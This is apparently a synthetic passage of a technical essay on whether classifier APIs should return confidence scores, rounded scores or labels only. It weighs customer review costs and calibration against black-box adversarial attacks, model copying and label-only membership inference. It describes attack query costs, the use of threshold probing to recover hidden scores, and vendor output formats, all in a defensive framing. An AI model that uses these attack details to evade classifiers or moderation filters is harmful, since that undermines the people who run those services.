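Suppose another batch has 1,000 items scored 0.86 and 1,000 scored 0.94. With exact scores, the customer reviews the first group for 1,000 and accepts the second, whose 60 errors cost 600, for a total of 1,600. With scores rounded to one decimal, all 2,000 items show 0.9. Reviewing them all costs 2,000, as does accepting them all, so rounding adds 400.

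There is a limit to this loss. For a rounding step $h$, the items that share a rounded value with the threshold cost the customer at most

$$\frac{h\,C_e}{4}$$

extra per item on average, provided the customer knows whether reviewing or accepting that whole group is cheaper. The worst case has the threshold in the middle of the step and half the items at each end. For one decimal and an error cost of 10, the limit is 0.25 per item, or 500 for the 2,000 items above. With two decimals it falls to 0.025, a fortieth of the cost of a review. All other items get the same treatment as before.

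Two decimals are therefore enough for most thresholds, but customers whose errors are very costly may need more. If an error costs as much as 500 reviews, the threshold is 0.998. A service that rounds to two decimals reports every score of 0.995 or higher as 1.00, so the customer has to review all the items in that range or none of them.

### Scores that promise too much

These savings assume that the scores are accurate. A classifier is well calibrated if its predictions at 0.70 are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which Chen and colleagues also use. It sorts the predictions into groups by score and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

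$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big| ,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$ and $n$ is the total.

Scores with a small average calibration error can still lead to an expensive mistake. Suppose the classifier reports 0.96 for the 2,000 doubtful items, although only 70% of its labels there are right. The average calibration error is 0.2 × 0.26, or about 0.05. But the customer with a threshold of 0.9 now accepts all 10,000 items and pays 6,800, the same as with no scores at all.

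A customer who sees exact scores can correct this by checking 100 items scored 0.96. The check would find about 30 errors instead of the expected four or so, and raising the threshold to 0.98 would bring the cost back to 2,800. AWS recommends essentially the same procedure for face matching, in which the customer collects typical pairs of pictures, labels them, and tries different thresholds until the results are good enough. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule with a single threshold is no longer the best choice when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

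Rounding to one decimal would prevent the repair, because 0.96 and 0.99 both become 1.0. The rounding hides differences between high scores from attackers, but if the classifier is overconfident, it also hides doubtful cases from customers.

Disguised scores can mislead customers who use the gap between the top two classes to find ambiguous pictures. Chen and colleagues report that AAA improves calibration on average, but it misstates this gap by design.

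None of the defense studies discussed here measures how much customers lose through wrong decisions or extra reviews when scores are coarser or missing. They report accuracy, calibration or the size of the change to the scores. An operator can estimate this loss from past data by rounding the stored scores and repeating the calculation above with customers' own costs.

### What services return today

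Chen and colleagues expect services to keep returning scores because users need them to judge a prediction. Current practice is more varied.

AWS's face matching returns detailed results. According to AWS's *Comparing faces in images*, as of September 2026, callers can set the minimum similarity for a match, which defaults to 80%, and they get a numeric similarity for each matching face. The example response also gives the confidence that a bounding box contains a face, to 14 decimal places. AWS's *SearchFacesByImage* (April 2024) describes a search of a whole collection that returns matches in order of similarity. Suya and colleagues reported in 2023 that models from Clarifai returned scores for at most 200 classes.

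Moderation services tend to return coarser results. As of September 2026, Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* rates how likely each picture is to contain adult, spoof, medical, violent and racy content, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Google Cloud (2016) explained that these ratings are based on a score between 0 and 1 that the model computes for each category, and suggested that customers check by hand only the pictures rated "possible" or higher. One of Google Cloud's programming libraries still has a numeric confidence field for adult content, but Google has marked it obsolete.

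Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision V1 API*, as of June 2026, describes words such as "likely" as a way to give customers "highly stable results across model upgrades", not as a defense against attackers. This stability is an advantage of coarse output. A customer who has tuned a threshold of 0.87 to one model may get different error rates from the next, but the provider can adjust the range of scores labeled "likely" so that the word keeps its meaning.

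Microsoft's *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety* (September 2024) describes severity levels from 0 to 7 for text. For images, the service returns only 0, 2, 4 and 6, each combining two neighbouring levels. A customer who wants to block images at level 5 and above has to either block level 4 too or let level 5 through. By June 2026, Microsoft described four levels for both text and images in its Foundry content filters: safe, low, medium and high.

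Severity is also different from confidence. A classifier can be sure that one picture shows mild violence but unsure whether a blurred one shows something extreme. A severity level indicates how bad the content is, but not how likely the classifier is to be wrong, so customers can't use it to apply Chow's rule.

Developers also use language models as classifiers, for instance by asking whether a message is spam. The equivalent of a confidence score is the log probability (logprob) of the word or word fragment the model produces. A logprob of −0.01 corresponds to a probability of 0.99, and −0.36 to 0.70.

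These numbers have become harder to get. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* (April 2026) says that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* (a thread on OpenAI's forum, read as of May 2026), a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Other tests in the thread, on GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, returned the logprob of the chosen word. Requests for two or more alternatives caused server errors on every model tested except GPT-5.1, though one user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4. Models newer than these may behave differently.

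Gaps in logprob support affect people who use the numbers for deferral. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a forum post from January 2026, a developer wanted to use logprobs as a simple confidence signal for classification labels. The logprobs disappeared when the developer requested the answer in a fixed data format, which is normally how a program would receive a label. Microsoft's sample response for GPT-5 had an empty logprob field in May 2026. Google's Gemini models didn't support logprobs through their OpenAI-compatible interface in December 2025, according to a reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*.

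OpenAI's error message gives no reason for the restriction, so calling it a defense would be a guess, but the effect on customers is the same either way. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user asks for other ways to measure confidence. If the model's answers vary, one way is to ask the same question 20 times and count how often each answer appears. That multiplies the price by 20, and at a true frequency of 0.70 the estimate is still typically off by 0.10.

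### Scores for verified customers only

An operator can also return only labels to the public and give scores to customers who have verified their identity. Tying outputs to identity has some precedent. In *Model-specific API parameter errors*, code that a developer posted on OpenAI's forum requests summaries of a model's reasoning only for accounts with a verified identity. One developer's code is weak evidence of OpenAI's policy, but it shows that the arrangement is technically simple.

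Giving scores only to verified accounts would help more by identifying who has them than by hiding them from everyone else. A verified account is harder to replace, so suspending it has some effect, and the operator can trace its queries to a person or company. Both advantages would exist even if verified accounts received only labels.

Attackers can get around verification by stealing an account, paying a customer for access, or setting up a company that looks legitimate. A customer may also build a public website that displays the scores, which makes them available to everyone again. One verified attacker who trains a good surrogate can share it with others, who then need no scores from the service.

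Verification can still be worth the trouble, and moderation is the clearest example. Suppose a social network uses an outside service to filter pictures. An attacker who tests altered pictures on the network collects violations and loses accounts. But if anyone can open an account with the outside service, the attacker can test the pictures there, with full scores and no violations, and upload only the one that works. If the network sets its own threshold, the result may be less certain, but the classifier is the same.

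### Copying and privacy

Operators may also restrict outputs because scores make it easier to copy a model and to infer whether a particular record was in its training data. These reasons are weaker than they first appear. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments with simple models, attackers who saw only labels needed about a hundred times as many queries but could still make accurate copies. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker can infer whether a record was in the training data by measuring how much an input has to change before its label changes, since models tend to be more stable on examples they were trained on. This attack worked about as well as attacks that used scores. A hundredfold increase in the queries needed to copy a model may justify hiding scores where a few extra queries per adversarial example would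 not, but neither result supports a claim that returning only labels keeps a model or its training data secret.

### The formats side by side

The table compares the formats for an operator who keeps the same classifier. The costs are for the examples in this section, per 10,000 items.

| Output | What an attacker gains | What a customer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full scores | Sees every small step towards the boundary; 323 queries on average for the fastest untargeted L2 attack without a surrogate in BlackboxBench | Nothing |
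| Scores with two decimals | Loses sight of very small steps but can take larger ones; success rate unmeasured | Little, except with thresholds very close to 0 or 1 |
| Scores with one decimal | Has about ten thresholds to search along, plus the decision boundary | Between nothing and 4,000, depending on the threshold and the calibration |
| Top-k with scores | Loses almost nothing in untargeted attacks; needs a starting picture for most targeted ones | Scores of unlisted classes, which matter when averaging models |
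| Top-k without scores | Sees changes in rank, which help most near a tie | Thresholds, selective review and comparisons between pictures: 4,000 |
| Label only | Has only the decision boundary; 1.5 to 4 times as many queries as with full scores in BlackboxBench | The same 4,000, and also the second choices |

Customers mainly use confidence scores to find doubtful cases for review. They can't do this if the classifier returns only labels, and a list of the top k labels without scores helps them little more than a single label does. Rounding scores to two decimals affects customers much less, so an operator should test it before choosing anything coarser.

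### A face-matching gate

An office might let employees open a door by sending a photo from their phones, which the system compares with the one on file. The system only needs to return "accepted" or "rejected". Employees have no use for a similarity score of 93.7, so they lose nothing if the operator hides it, and the operator should do so even if it delays an attacker only a little.

The operator still needs the scores, so they belong in a log that the phone can't read. Staff can use the log to set the threshold and to notice when a new camera lowers the similarity of genuine matches. AWS reports a test by iBeta, an accredited laboratory, with high-quality photographs and a threshold of 95. Across six demographic groups, the lowest true match rate was 99.97185% and the lowest true non-match rate was 99.99988%. At those rates, the gate would turn away an employee about once in 3,550 attempts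 and admit a random stranger about once in 830,000. The second figure doesn't measure the risk from a stranger who alters the photograph on purpose.

For that attacker, a limit on failed attempts matters more than hiding the score. The modified RayS attack needed about 100 flagged queries for an untargeted change, which would take 20 days at five rejections a day. Imitating a particular employee is a targeted attack, which usually takes longer. An attacker with a similar face-matching model might need only a few attempts, so the operator should test for this too. Employees whom the gate wrongly rejects need a person they can contact, and AWS recommends human review for decisions that affect someone's access to services.

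### A moderation service with customer thresholds

The second service filters pictures for many websites. A children's site may want to remove anything with a score above 0.2, while a medical forum may allow scores up to 0.8 and have staff review the cases in between. If the service returned only labels, both sites would have to use the same threshold.

If customers can send a threshold with every request, an attacker can recover most of the score information even when the service returns only "above" or "below". Seven requests with different thresholds are enough to find a score to within 0.01. A search attack needs only one request to test each change to a picture, because the attacker can set the threshold to the current picture's score and see whether the changed picture lands above or below it. Thresholds should therefore be an account setting that customers can change only occasionally.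 This arrangement suits customers who need only a decision.

Customers need numeric scores if they send doubtful pictures to reviewers, rank pictures or combine several models. A reasonable starting point is to give their verified accounts calibrated scores with two decimals. Their websites should keep the scores on their own servers and show uploaders only whether their picture was accepted.

Scores can also help these customers against label-only attacks. Attacks such as HopSkipJump produce pictures very close to the decision boundary, where a classifier with two classes gives a score near 0.5. A website that sends everything between 0.2 and 0.8 to a reviewer would catch these pictures. The attacker can respond by pushing the score below 0.2, but that normally takes a larger change, which a person is more likely to notice. A website that receives only labels can't set up this check.

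The operator should then run the strongest label-only and score-based attacks against the two-decimal output. If the label-only attacks are as fast as the score-based ones, removing the scores would not slow the attacker, and customers would have to go back to accepting every label or reviewing every picture.
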